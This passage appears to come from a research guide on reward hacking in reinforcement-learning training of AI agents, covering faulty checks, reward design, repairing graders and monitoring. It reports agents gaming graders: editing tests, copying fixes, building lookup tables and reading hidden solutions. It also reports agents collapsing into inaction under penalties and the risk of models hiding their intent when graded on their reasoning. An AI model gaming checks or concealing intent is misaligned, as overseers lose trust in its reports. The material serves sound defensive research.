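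The researchers also prove a limit on automatic corrections. Suppose a check accepts two answers, A and B, and only one is right. The training record is the same whichever answer is right, so a correction that makes B less likely helps only if B is the wrong one, and otherwise does harm. No method that relies only on the check's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers. This limit applies to the common penalty for drifting from the starting model.

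Audits supply the missing information by having someone establish whether an accepted output is really correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to calculate a correction to each training update. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of rewarding errors, the model becomes less likely to produce wrong outputs that the check accepts and more likely to produce correct ones. They tested it on simple choice problems and on a language model whose reward was rising while its correctness fell. The correction reversed the fall even though they audited only some of the outputs.

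Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, replacing the faulty check with a perfect one on some training steps. Doing this on one step in ten mostly prevented a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every other step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. Adding a perfect check can therefore restore accuracy without removing the habit that the faulty check rewarded.

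### Can learned exploits spread?

Zhang cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that a model that learns to hack its reward can also become misaligned more broadly. Zhang suspects that weak tests are less likely to cause this, because the programs they wrongly accept look like honest attempts, and the broader misalignment seems to depend on the model's behaviour amounting to cheating. Zhang's experiment didn't test this.

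A low rate of visible cheating is only partly reassuring. Zhang also cites work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which correct rewards reduced the rate of hacking to 3%, but the model kept the ability to hack. An exploit such as overwriting the tests may therefore be more serious than its effect on accuracy alone suggests.

### Which errors to fix first

The evidence comes mostly from small models and tasks with short answers. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and that none had examined training agents with faulty checks. Deciding which errors to fix first in an agent's check is therefore partly a matter of judgement.

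The most urgent errors are false acceptances that one habit can trigger on many tasks, especially if the habit gets in the way of doing the task properly. The keyword check for refunds has this fault because an agent can write "confirm" in every chat. Before training, the team can sample runs from the starting model and label them using the ledger and the form replies. They can then compare the runs where the agent wrote the word with other attempts at the same tasks. If the word is common and those runs break the rule more often, the arithmetic experiments suggest a risk of collapse. If they break it less often, the model may still stop improving early.

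Checks that give nearly every attempt the same score come next. A short trial run will reveal the problem, and measuring selection error on prepared cases will show whether the check distinguishes good work from bad. When two checks have similar selection errors, the optimistic one should usually be repaired first.

False rejections become urgent when they affect a whole class of valid work, such as every refund conversation in Spanish. The agent might learn to reply to those customers in English, or learn nothing from their conversations.

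False acceptances confined to single tasks are a little less urgent to fix, at least for small models, but they make the training reward an unreliable measure of progress. They are also often concentrated in a few tasks. Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst of the 250 exercises would remove about half of the suspect rewards, although some of those repairs would be to the extra tests.

Rare errors can be fixed last if they really are random. Rerunning the check on the same saved outputs is a quick way to test this. An error that disappears on some runs is at least partly random, but a model might learn to use one that returns every time.

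## Turning a verdict into a reward

A check can judge every run correctly and still train bad behaviour, because the trainer has to convert its verdicts into a number. Suppose an agent must issue a $150 refund on each of two orders, and the refund rule requires the customer's confirmation for each. The ledger-based check gets every verdict right. Its author could turn those verdicts into a reward in at least four ways:

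- A hard gate pays 1 if the agent finishes the task without a violation, and 0 otherwise.
- A penalty scheme pays 1 for finishing and subtracts 0.1 for each violation.
- A credit scheme pays 1 for finishing and adds 0.1 for each confirmation form the customer accepts.
- A fraction scheme pays the share of refunds that kept the rule.

| Run | Gate | Penalty | Credit | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
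| Two refunds, both confirmed | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Two refunds, one confirmed | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| One refund, confirmed | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |
| No refunds, but the customer accepts 15 forms | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0/0 |

Only the gate scores the correct run clearly above all the others. Under the credit scheme, an agent gets the highest reward by repeatedly sending the customer forms. The fraction scheme gives the same reward for half the job as for all of it, and its author has to decide what reward to assign to 0/0. An author can fill in a table like this before training, and any bad run that scores at least as high as the correct one exposes a loophole in the scoring.

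The penalty scheme ranks these five runs sensibly, but breaking the rule can still earn a higher expected reward. Suppose one customer in five ignores the form. Asking for the second confirmation then has an 80% chance of finishing the task, for an expected reward of 0.8, while skipping it guarantees 0.9. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) recommends against penalties because a large enough reward can always outweigh one. Its agent instead finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the most rewarding of those. If the reward for a task can't exceed 1, a penalty above 1 also works, because any run that breaks the rule scores below zero. But both solutions give the agent more reason to do nothing, since an idle agent breaks no rules.

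If perfect runs are rare, the gate gives most groups of attempts all zeros, which provide no training signal. It also doesn't lower the reward for breaking a second rule once a run has broken one.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compared gates with softer schemes on a driving benchmark that gives zero to any drive that breaks a safety rule. Training a 3-billion-parameter model directly on this gated score lowered the score from 0.651 to 0.612 on ordinary scenes. The paper's own method, which raises a penalty's weight while violations exceed a target rate and lowers it once they don't, reached 0.774. However, three of the four fixed-weight schemes did worse than the gate, so the result supports adjusting penalties during training more than it supports penalties in general.

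### When doing nothing pays best

Suppose a model attempts a hard task that pays 1, with a success probability of 0.05. Each attempt commits two violations on average, at a penalty of 0.1 each. Acting is worth

0.05 × 1 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.15

and doing nothing is worth 0, so training favours doing nothing. Acting would pay if the success probability were above 0.2 or the penalty below 0.025. A penalty that suits a competent model can therefore stop a weaker one from trying, and most models are weak at a task when training on it starts.

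A fair penalty for wrong answers may not be enough either. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A rational agent would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ), which is one half when λ is 1. But a model that learns by small updates can drift toward declining every question, and may take extremely long to recover. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent this.

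The sum above also depends on the trainer adding the two signals before GRPO normalises them into advantages. Some methods normalise each signal separately and then add the results. In an example group of 40 attempts, 20 do nothing and 20 act. Each of the 20 that act commits two violations, and one of them succeeds. The table shows the average advantage of the 20 that act.

| Penalty per violation | Expected reward for acting | Added, then normalised | Normalised, then added |
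|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.44 | −0.84 |
| 0.01 | +0.03 | +0.10 | −0.84 |

The last column is the same in both rows because dividing the penalties by their own standard deviation cancels their size. Cutting the penalty to a tenth to make acting worthwhile would therefore change nothing. Restoring the balance in this group would require multiplying the normalised violation signal by less than 0.16.

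Adding first doesn't fully solve the problem. If eight attempts all act and each has a 5% chance of success, there is a 66% chance (0.95^8) that none succeeds. The rewards then differ only in their penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up even tiny differences, producing a full-sized update toward whichever attempt broke the fewest rules.

Adding rewards before normalising them can lose differences between attempts that normalising each reward separately preserves. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two attempts scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, where one attempt fails both. If the trainer adds the rewards first, the other attempt gets an advantage of about 0.71 whether it passes one or both. Normalising separately gives it 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two. Adding first also changes the weights the author chose, because a signal that varies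 more within the group gets more influence, as Girgis and colleagues show. They also say that separate normalisation doesn't preserve the original objective either. An author should therefore work out the advantage of an idle run under the exact formula the trainer uses.

Liu and colleagues also found that models tend to maximise whichever reward is easiest, sometimes even when it has a low weight. Their remedy is to give the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold. An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so a shop could reward compliance only if the refund goes through. The drawback is that breaking rules in a failed attempt then doesn't lower the reward.

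### Penalising actions as they happen

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the reward for finishing the task and adds a signal for each action. For an assistant that makes phone calls for customers, one rule might be not to call outside business hours. Breaking such a rule often helps finish the task, so a reward for the outcome alone can't teach the assistant to follow it.

Before each action takes effect, a deterministic program reads the current state and the proposed action. If the action breaks a rule, such as deleting a directory tree, the trainer applies a penalty to the words that made up that action. If the action meets an outstanding obligation, such as reading a file before changing it, the trainer applies a credit in the same way. The trainer normalises the outcome and path signals separately, then combines them. (An idle run contains no offending action to penalise or credit, so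 the arithmetic for whole attempts is only a rough guide here.)

The path signal can teach something even when every attempt fails, provided that some attempts break rules and others don't. Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid all unproductive steps by taking none.
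2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action.
4. Make sure the model sometimes performs the compliant action, if necessary by showing it a few scripted examples, and define that action so that the model can't fake it.

One task demonstrates the fourth rule. Writing to a protected file silently did nothing unless the agent had first read an access file and requested permission. The model never read the access file, so it never received the credit for doing so, and every method that relied on rewards alone ended with a 0% success rate. One scripted example was enough to reach a 100% success rate on new instances.

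On TerminalBench, where agents work through a command line, Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model with five random seeds per method:

| | With path penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The penalty cut violations by more than four-fifths (Li and Shi say "roughly sixfold", which is about right), and the agent was still taking actions. But both versions failed about nine tasks in ten, so the result can't show whether a capable agent would keep its success rate under the penalty. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, where the models did succeed, nearly all episodes became free of violations. The chart of those results gives three seeds in its title and five in its caption. A coding agent ran the experiments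 and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's direction, so the published code is worth checking before relying on the error bars.

### What happened when the signals were wrong

An appendix to *RLVP* compares five reward signals by training a 30-billion-parameter model on each, with three seeds, to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. A penalty for faulty steps, with no outcome reward or credit, drove success to essentially zero on every seed. Adding a credit for progress prevented this collapse on one of the three seeds. None of the three signals without a penalty caused a collapse, even a credit for any valid step, which Li and Shi had designed to be easy to game. A signal can therefore have a loophole without causing a collapse in a short training run.

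Another experiment complicates Li and Shi's main claim. On airline tasks in the style of τ-bench, general rules such as "confirm before calling" made the agent stop placing risky calls, and it collapsed into inaction within a few iterations. Rules taken from the airline's own policy avoided the collapse but didn't beat the outcome reward alone. Li and Shi recommend penalties for rules that don't determine success, but in this experiment such rules led to the collapse. It seems safer to test each set of rules in a short trial run than to assume that an outcome reward will keep the agent working.

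The paper also tests the model's own judgement of its actions in place of the rule program. In one setting, this judge caught every violation, and about 6% of its reports were false alarms. Training with it left 0.94 violations per episode and no successes, compared with 0.38 violations and a success rate of 0.33 with the rule program. The paper calls the rule program "decisive" on every seed, but a mean success rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47 is what you would get if one seed succeeded completely and two failed completely. The comparison still suggests that a few false penalties can greatly affect training when penalties are the main signal.

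A reward function can teach an agent to avoid errors without a separate check for each one. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises an agent whenever it receives a response it has already seen in the same episode. If every forbidden action returns the same error message, the agent receives no penalty for its first forbidden action but is penalised for each later one, even if it tries a different action. But this rule would also penalise an agent for looking at an unchanged payment ledger twice, which is sensible before retrying a refund.

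### Credits that an agent can farm

If a model earns credit for each compliant act, it may repeat the act just to earn more, as with the 15 forms. When Li and Shi gave an 8-billion-parameter model credit for running tests and editing code, its test runs rose to 7.6 per episode with one seed and 12.9 with another, but it fixed no bugs. They note that the credit explains part of this rise, though penalised behaviour also fell. In other tasks, episodes became longer and over-compliant when the credits stayed on after the model had learned the rules, so they suggest phasing the credits out.

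*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models repeating the early steps of a solution to collect partial credit. Its remedy is to have a language model flag circular reasoning and to subtract 0.3 if the final answer is wrong. The total can't fall below zero, so an attempt that has earned less than 0.3 loses less than the full penalty.

Rewarding each obligation only once is simpler. The task creates two obligations, one confirmation for each order, and each can earn 0.1 once. Fifteen forms for the same order then earn 0.1 instead of 1.5. The list of obligations has to come from the task, because an agent that could add to it, perhaps by proposing refunds nobody asked for, could collect extra reward.

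Potential-based shaping is a more general solution. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies rewards added to guide a learner toward a goal. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, recounts a well-known failure of such rewards in Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle simulation. The learner earned a reward for moving toward its destination and received no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

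The solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

at each step, where γ is the discount the learner applies to later rewards. Moving toward the goal earns a bonus, and moving away gives it back. With γ = 1, riding in a circle earns exactly zero. For the refund task, Φ could be 0.1 for each order with an accepted form. The first form for an order earns 0.1, a repeat earns nothing, and cancelling and resubmitting it earns −0.1 and then +0.1.

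Ng and colleagues proved that such a bonus never changes which behaviour is best, and that any other added reward, apart from one that rescales the original, can change it in some environment. Potential-based shaping therefore works for rewarding progress, but it can't enforce a rule that the original reward ignores, because a penalty for breaking that rule is meant to change which behaviour is best.

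The shaping bonus also does little when a trainer gives each run a single total reward. With γ = 1, the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the starting one. The guarantee requires the final potential to be zero when an episode ends, so every attempt at the same task gets the same total bonus, and GRPO subtracts it. A reward designer could keep the final potential, which limits the bonus to 0.2 here, but an agent would then earn some reward for collecting forms even if it issued no refunds. Li and Shi also call one of their credits a potential, but they describe a reward each time the number of remaining proof goals falls and no penalty when it rises. Without that penalty, an agent might gain extra reward by splitting a goal into several and closing each one.

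### When a model can make a rule stop applying

Rana and Ivanov combine a partial gate with a fraction in ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks that they generated with Anchor. The verifier calculates three scores out of 100. The constraint score c is the percentage of applicable constraints that passed, the optimality score o reflects how close the plan came to the best possible one, and the hygiene score h covers record-keeping. The reward is

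- 0.25c if any constraint failed
- 0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h if all of them passed

If seven of eight constraints pass, c is 87.5 and the reward is 21.9 points. If all eight pass, with an optimality of 80 and a hygiene of 100, the reward is 25 + 48 + 15 = 88. (On tasks that minimise spending, an optimality of 80 means overspending by about 4.5%.) Passing the eighth constraint therefore adds about 66 points, so an agent gains little by satisfying only most of the rules.

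The weights also determine how much each rule matters. The rule against changing unrelated records is a hygiene check, so on a task with six hygiene checks, an agent that breaks only this rule loses 2.5 points. A designer who cared about side effects would make the rule a constraint instead.

Constraints that return "not applicable" drop out of the percentage. Some checks decide this from the final state of the database, which the agent controls. If an agent that has passed seven of eight constraints makes the eighth inapplicable, it scores seven out of seven, and its reward rises from 21.9 to as much as 100 without any improvement in compliance. A fraction can also reward an agent for padding its record with compliant actions, since one unconfirmed refund out of two scores 50%, but one out of 20 scores 95%.

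Rana and Ivanov anticipated the simplest version of this problem. When the agent must accept or reject orders, the reward is zero if it leaves every relevant record unchanged. When it must repair a broken plan, the reward is zero if the broken plan is still in place. They explain that these tasks would otherwise reward inactivity. An agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks. But an agent that changes one relevant record passes the first check, so the other constraints still have to catch poor work. They used the formula for evaluation, and nobody has reported training a model on it.

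If a customer is owed $150, an agent can make the refund rule inapplicable by refunding only $100, which doesn't break the rule but fails the task. One defence is to decide from the task, before the run starts, which rules any correct run must trigger, and to count "not applicable" as a failure for those rules. The customer can't get the full $150 without a confirmed refund, so the refund rule must apply. If a customer only asks about delivery times, no refund is needed and the rule can be left out of the score.

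## Repairing a check and maintaining it during training

Even a well-tested check usually needs repairs once training starts, because the model tries far more approaches than any audit does. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe such repairs in detail in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents, using 147 training environments. Although they had audited the environments beforehand, they merged 305 fixes into 114 of the environments' code repositories during training. They first noticed many of the faults in the model's runs rather than in code reviews.

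### A repair in six steps

Suppose the shop missed the store-credit loophole before training. The agent starts giving customers $150 in credit without asking, and the refund check finds nothing because it reads only the payment ledger. The shop decides that credit should count. The author can then repair the check as follows:

1. Reproduce the exploit. Save the run with all its records as a should-trigger case, and confirm that the current check misses it.
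2. Find the rest of the family by listing other ways to get the same effect. The agent might send a gift card, issue a discount code, or combine an $80 refund with $40 in credit. Write a case for each, and hide a few from whoever will edit the check.
3. Change the written rule, then the check. The rule now limits the total value returned on an order by any means, so the check adds up every ledger that records value leaving the shop.
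4. Rerun both halves of the suite, including the hidden cases.
5. Regrade archived correct runs. In one of them, the agent sent a free replacement for a broken $130 lamp. The new check counts the lamp as returned value and reports a violation. The shop never meant to require confirmation for replacements, so the rule needs an exception.
6. Record the new version, the reason for the change and the training step at which it took effect. Otherwise, nobody will know whether a later drop in reward came from a stricter check or a worse model.

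Each run in the archive should be confirmed by a person or an end-state check, because passing the old check is not enough. Rajan examined 873 runs from a set that other researchers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix on a case described in the bug report. A repaired check may be right to reject such a run.

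When the repair is a new test, Rajan checks that it accepts the developers' correct fix and rejects the exploit it targets.

### Why a narrow patch moves the exploit

When a repair blocks only the exploit that was found, the model often switches to a close variant. In one of Zarov and colleagues' coding environments, agents could read the developers' fix in the project's version history. After the team removed the later history, an audit found that agents in 24 of 66 runs downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub instead. Those runs scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

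Another environment asked agents to write a C compiler. The test programs were public, and the compiler gcc was available because agents needed it for the final steps of a build. An agent could run gcc on the test programs and store the outputs in a table. To defend against this, the environment graded on copies of the programs with different variable names and spacing.

One agent built a lookup table of program outputs that ignored names, comments and spacing when matching programs. It gave the right output for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. The team then altered the programs more deeply, for example by writing constants differently and adding redundant parentheses, and the table failed on 98.6% of them. The team considers generating new programs for each build the only complete fix, because a table can't contain outputs for programs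 that didn't exist when the agent made it.

Zarov and colleagues summarise the lesson as "Close the property, not the symptom." Several of their tasks required agents to build software from scratch in a particular language. One agent's database server, supposedly written in Rust, started a server written in Python. Another agent's compiler called gcc, and a third copied an existing library into its own code under a new name. A list of banned programs would have needed an entry for each trick.

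The team instead checked at build time whether the software met the "from scratch" requirement. For Rust, the build rejected unapproved dependencies, functions that start other programs, and a class of low-level code that could hide calls to other programs.

### Repairs that reject good work

A broad repair can reject valid runs. If the refund check blocked the exploit by failing every run that uses the credit tool, it would also fail an agent that gave a customer $20 in credit as an apology. In 23 of their environments, Zarov and colleagues had to fix problems such as protections that blocked legitimate builds or graders that hid results.

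They therefore treat a new warning sign only as information before letting it block anything. Their network filter has a mode that logs the requests it would refuse but lets them through. When a comparison suggests that an agent has changed a protected file, the system measures again before acting. It also repeats the comparison at every later call, so one false alarm doesn't count against the rest of the run.

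An author can do the same with a whole check by running the new version beside the old one and inspecting the cases where their results differ before using the new version to set rewards. If the exploit is spreading quickly, it may be better to pause training on the affected tasks during this comparison.

### Design habits that prevent faults

Some faults are easier to prevent than to repair.

| Habit | Reason | What can happen without it |
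|---|---|---|
| Parse once and strictly | The check and the tool should act on the same values | The check reads "1,50" as 150, but the payment tool reads it as 1.5 |
| Normalise before comparing | One value can have several spellings | A rule protects the folder /tests, and the agent writes to /work/../tests, which is the same place |
| List what is allowed | Nobody can list everything that should be forbidden | A check restricts refunds and credit, so the agent sends a gift card |
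| Read committed state | Only saved changes last | The agent marks an order "refunded", passes the check, then cancels the database change before saving it |
| Make verdicts repeatable | The same run should always earn the same reward | A check compares a delivery date with today's date, so last week's correct run now fails |
| Set time limits | A program may never finish | One endless loop ties up the grading server and delays every other run |
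| Treat a crashed check as an error | A crash is not evidence that the agent failed | The ledger server goes down, and every refund that hour scores zero |
| Log the reason for each verdict | A check can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason | A check rejects every conversation in Spanish, and the log contains only zeros |
| Keep the tests and grader out of reach | An agent that can edit them can set its own reward | The agent replaces a test file with one that always passes |

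Allow-lists still need care, because an approved source can contain the answer. Zarov and colleagues found that a public registry of Go packages would serve later versions of the project an agent was supposed to repair. They had to block that project and its copies before allowing the rest of the registry.

Repeatability can also fail when agents work in parallel. In 24 environments, agents interfered with one another through shared files, counters or graders, so a verdict could depend on timing. A useful way to find such faults is to look for identical or nearly identical patches that received different grades (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

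If the grader runs out of memory mainly on long programs, counting each crash as a failure would discourage long programs even when they are correct. But if the trainer drops every run on which the check crashes, an agent can escape a bad grade by causing a crash. Zarov and colleagues rejected a design that would have stopped grading whenever a security barrier failed to start, because agents could have escaped grading by disabling the barrier. As with unreadable files, the verdict should depend on whether the agent or the server caused the crash.

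Logs also need protection, because a helpful explanation can reveal the answer to the model. In 60 of Zarov and colleagues' environments, the model received some form of the reference answer, most often through feedback or error messages. One environment listed every hidden test by name after each failed attempt. The repaired environments show the model only whether it was correct, along with scores and counts. People can read the full reasons in a log stored elsewhere.

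### Keeping the grader and the answers out of reach

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known tricks in coding tasks, including editing or deleting the tests and exiting early with a code that signals success. Restricting what the agent can edit is usually the easiest defence. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies reducing reward hacking by changing a model's internal representations, acknowledges that restricting permissions on the tests is generally simpler.

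Two other training teams separated the tests from the agent's changes. The Beam team graded each patch in a separate environment, so changes to the agent's environment couldn't directly affect the verifier. *Maco-RL* (2026) isolated and restored the protected test files, so an agent's edits to them didn't affect the final score.

Zarov and colleagues' agents had administrator access to their sandbox, an isolated working environment, and could rewrite almost any file there, so the team trusted nothing inside it. They kept reference answers on another server and added hidden tests to the sandbox only when an agent submitted its work. That server also compared the sandbox's files with a record from the start of the run. The record included each file's change time, which, unlike its modification time, an agent can't reset on Linux without permission to set the system clock.

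These precautions don't help if the answer is available in the agent's workspace. In *Maco-RL*, one agent retrieved a fix from the version history, and another copied the code it was supposed to write from a leftover build folder. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes an agent that installed a newer release of the software it had to repair and read the fix there.

### What to watch during training

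Xiaomi's team removed leftover answers, then told a "hack agent" to look for others. They repeated both steps until the agent found no working exploit in any environment. Their monitoring still confirmed some hacking during training. It stayed below 2% of runs, but that figure includes only the hacks their system recognised.

The most direct way to monitor a check is to get independent judgements of a random sample of the runs it accepts. Suppose a team examines 200 accepted runs and finds 10 that are wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 9%. If a later sample of the same size contains 40 errors, accepted errors are clearly becoming more common, even if the reward curve looks normal. The independent judgements should not be used in the reward, because a model could learn to exploit them too.

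A sudden jump in reward, or a task on which every attempt suddenly passes, is another reason to read the runs. Genuine learning can cause either, so neither proves that the check has failed. Comparing runs from just before and just after the change should show what the model started doing differently.

The team should also plot quantities that the check does not measure, such as the length of each run, the number of database writes or, in the access-policy experiment, the number of cited features. When Xiaomi's team trained models on test results without an additional grader for quality, runs quickly grew longer. Audits also found more code that hid errors or weakened input validation. Such code can help a patch pass its tests but make the software harder to maintain.

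Near-identical accepted runs can reveal a simple trick, so Zarov and colleagues look for many runs with exactly the same score. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Of 225 runs, 53 ended with a score of exactly 28.74, which was 75% of the best honest score. An interpreter could earn it by printing "error" for every input. The team also rebuilds the three highest-scoring submissions in each environment to see what they do. In a graphics task, the top three owed about 80% of their scores to a function that always reported failure, because failure was the expected result in most of the cases.

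Scoring deliberately useless programs before training would catch many of these faults. Zarov and colleagues recommend testing empty outputs and programs that always pass or always fail, all of which should score about zero. They also simulated random guessing in a cryptography task, where a program had to accept valid inputs and reject invalid ones. The grader multiplied the share of valid inputs the program accepted by the share of invalid inputs it rejected. A program that always accepts scores 1 × 0 = 0, but one that guesses randomly scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Across the whole task, the random guesser would have scored about 12,200, roughly eight times as much as a partly working reference program. Youden's index would give both programs, the one that always accepts and the one that guesses, a score of zero.

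Zarov and colleagues audited between 10,000 and 100,000 runs at a time, every one to three days. They searched for suspicious patterns, such as attempts to read the grader's files, and confirmed each finding in the original logs before acting. OpenAI recommends faster reactions to dangerous behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, its September 2026 guidelines call for tamper-proof records of agent activity and live monitoring that can alert a person on duty and automatically pause a run.

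### Planting exploits to count their use

A loophole is hard to monitor when nobody knows what it looks like. Hack-verifiable environments, like the terminal tasks mentioned earlier, avoid this problem because their designers plant known exploits in them. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built a set of these environments by adding a simulated file system to 21 text games.

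Some games have a hidden file in the file system with the solution, and the program records a hack whenever the agent reads it. Other games have a deliberate bug in the rules. For example, one version of Tower of Hanoi lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one, and the agent can discover this by reading the game's code. In two-player games, an agent can read its opponent's instructions or add text to what the opponent sees.

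Roth and colleagues gave each of 12 models five attempts at every game, with three rounds per attempt. On average, the models exploited a bug in 34.8% of the attempts where one was available, read a hidden solution in 12.7%, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% and tampered with the opponent's input in 3.8%. A model's result on one exploit did not reliably predict its results on others. GPT-5.4, for instance, never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of attempts.

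In separate experiments on some of the models, harder games usually led to more hacking. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Models that kept their memory between rounds almost always hacked again after the first time.

The program can record with certainty what an agent did, but not why. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might open a solution file out of curiosity, and that a weak model might trigger a bug by accident. The method also depends on the original game having no bugs of its own, and it can't find unknown loopholes.

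They tested finished models and leave training on the games to future work. An exploit in their games can help the agent win, so training on the games unchanged would reward cheating. A team could instead record each use of a planted exploit and withhold the reward. A rising count would be a sign that the model was looking for shortcuts, but a low count wouldn't show that it had stopped using loopholes nobody planted.

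### Continuing or returning to an earlier model

After repairing the check, the team can continue training the current model or return to a checkpoint, a copy saved earlier in training. Continuing takes less compute, and Zarov and colleagues did this. Xiaomi's team also fixed environments during training, and gave confirmed hacks a reward of zero before calculating advantages.

In the earlier group of eight attempts, two passed honestly and one used the loophole. This correction lowers the group's mean reward to 0.25. The advantage of the attempt that used the loophole, before dividing by the standard deviation, falls from +0.625 to −0.25, so training now discourages the loophole.

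However, this works only if some honest attempts still succeed. Suppose the exploit has spread so far that only 1% of attempts solve the task honestly. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one honest success is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, every attempt gets zero, so the repaired check provides no learning signal. If 10% of attempts were honest successes, 57% of groups would contain at least one. The case for going back therefore gets stronger the longer an exploit has dominated.

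A model may also keep using an exploit after a repair stops rewarding it. In the arithmetic experiments, models often kept using the rewarded word after a perfect check was added to the training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, but for an unusual case in which the prompt told two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, about a loophole. They used it in nearly every attempt during training, but almost never once the researchers removed that part of the prompt. The same fix isn't available when a model finds a loophole by itself, because there is no such prompt to remove.

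To test whether the model still tends to use the exploit, the team can compare the current model with the earlier checkpoint in a copy of the environment where the exploit still works. The repaired environment alone is a poor test because the model might resume the exploit wherever it still works. To choose the checkpoint, the team can regrade archived runs with the repaired check, find when the exploit first earned a reward, and pick a checkpoint from before then. They should repair the check before resuming training from that checkpoint, or the model may learn the exploit again.

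Published accounts of rollbacks after a faulty check are hard to find. The nearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its permissions. OpenAI hoped to run further reinforcement learning on the same base model. But the reported reason was the model's behaviour, not an exploit in a particular check, so little can be learned from the case about when a faulty reward justifies a rollback.

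Continuing training seems reasonable when an exploit was rare and confined to a few tasks. Going back to an earlier checkpoint is easier to justify when the exploit was common across many tasks or involved tampering with the grader, since hacks learned in coding environments can lead to broader misalignment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a wider review, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

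### Keeping the model's reasoning out of the reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to find exploits. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's September guidelines recommend withholding this reasoning from automated graders.

Suppose a model writes, "I'll issue this as store credit so the check won't find it." If the grader reads that sentence and gives the run a zero, the model can recover the reward by no longer using store credit to avoid the check, or by still doing so but leaving out the sentence. If training reinforces the second behaviour, the exploit continues and people lose evidence that would have helped them find it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes the related point that a model is easier to monitor if it states its intention to cheat.

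OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning, but it found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It analysed the effects and found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. These incidents are therefore weak evidence that a limited amount of accidental grading causes harm. The main argument for the policy is that stronger or longer pressure could teach models to hide their intentions.

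The drawback of this policy is that an exploit revealed only by the reasoning will keep earning a reward until someone repairs the check. People can still use the reasoning to find the exploit, then write a check that detects the action itself. In the store-credit example, the repaired check reads the credit ledger, so leaving out the incriminating sentence no longer helps.

The trainer should remove the reasoning from each run before passing it to any grader, including a language model that looks for reward hacking. An engineer can easily test this by deleting or replacing the reasoning in saved runs, leaving every action unchanged, and grading the runs again. If a deterministic check then gives any run a different reward, the check is still receiving the reasoning.
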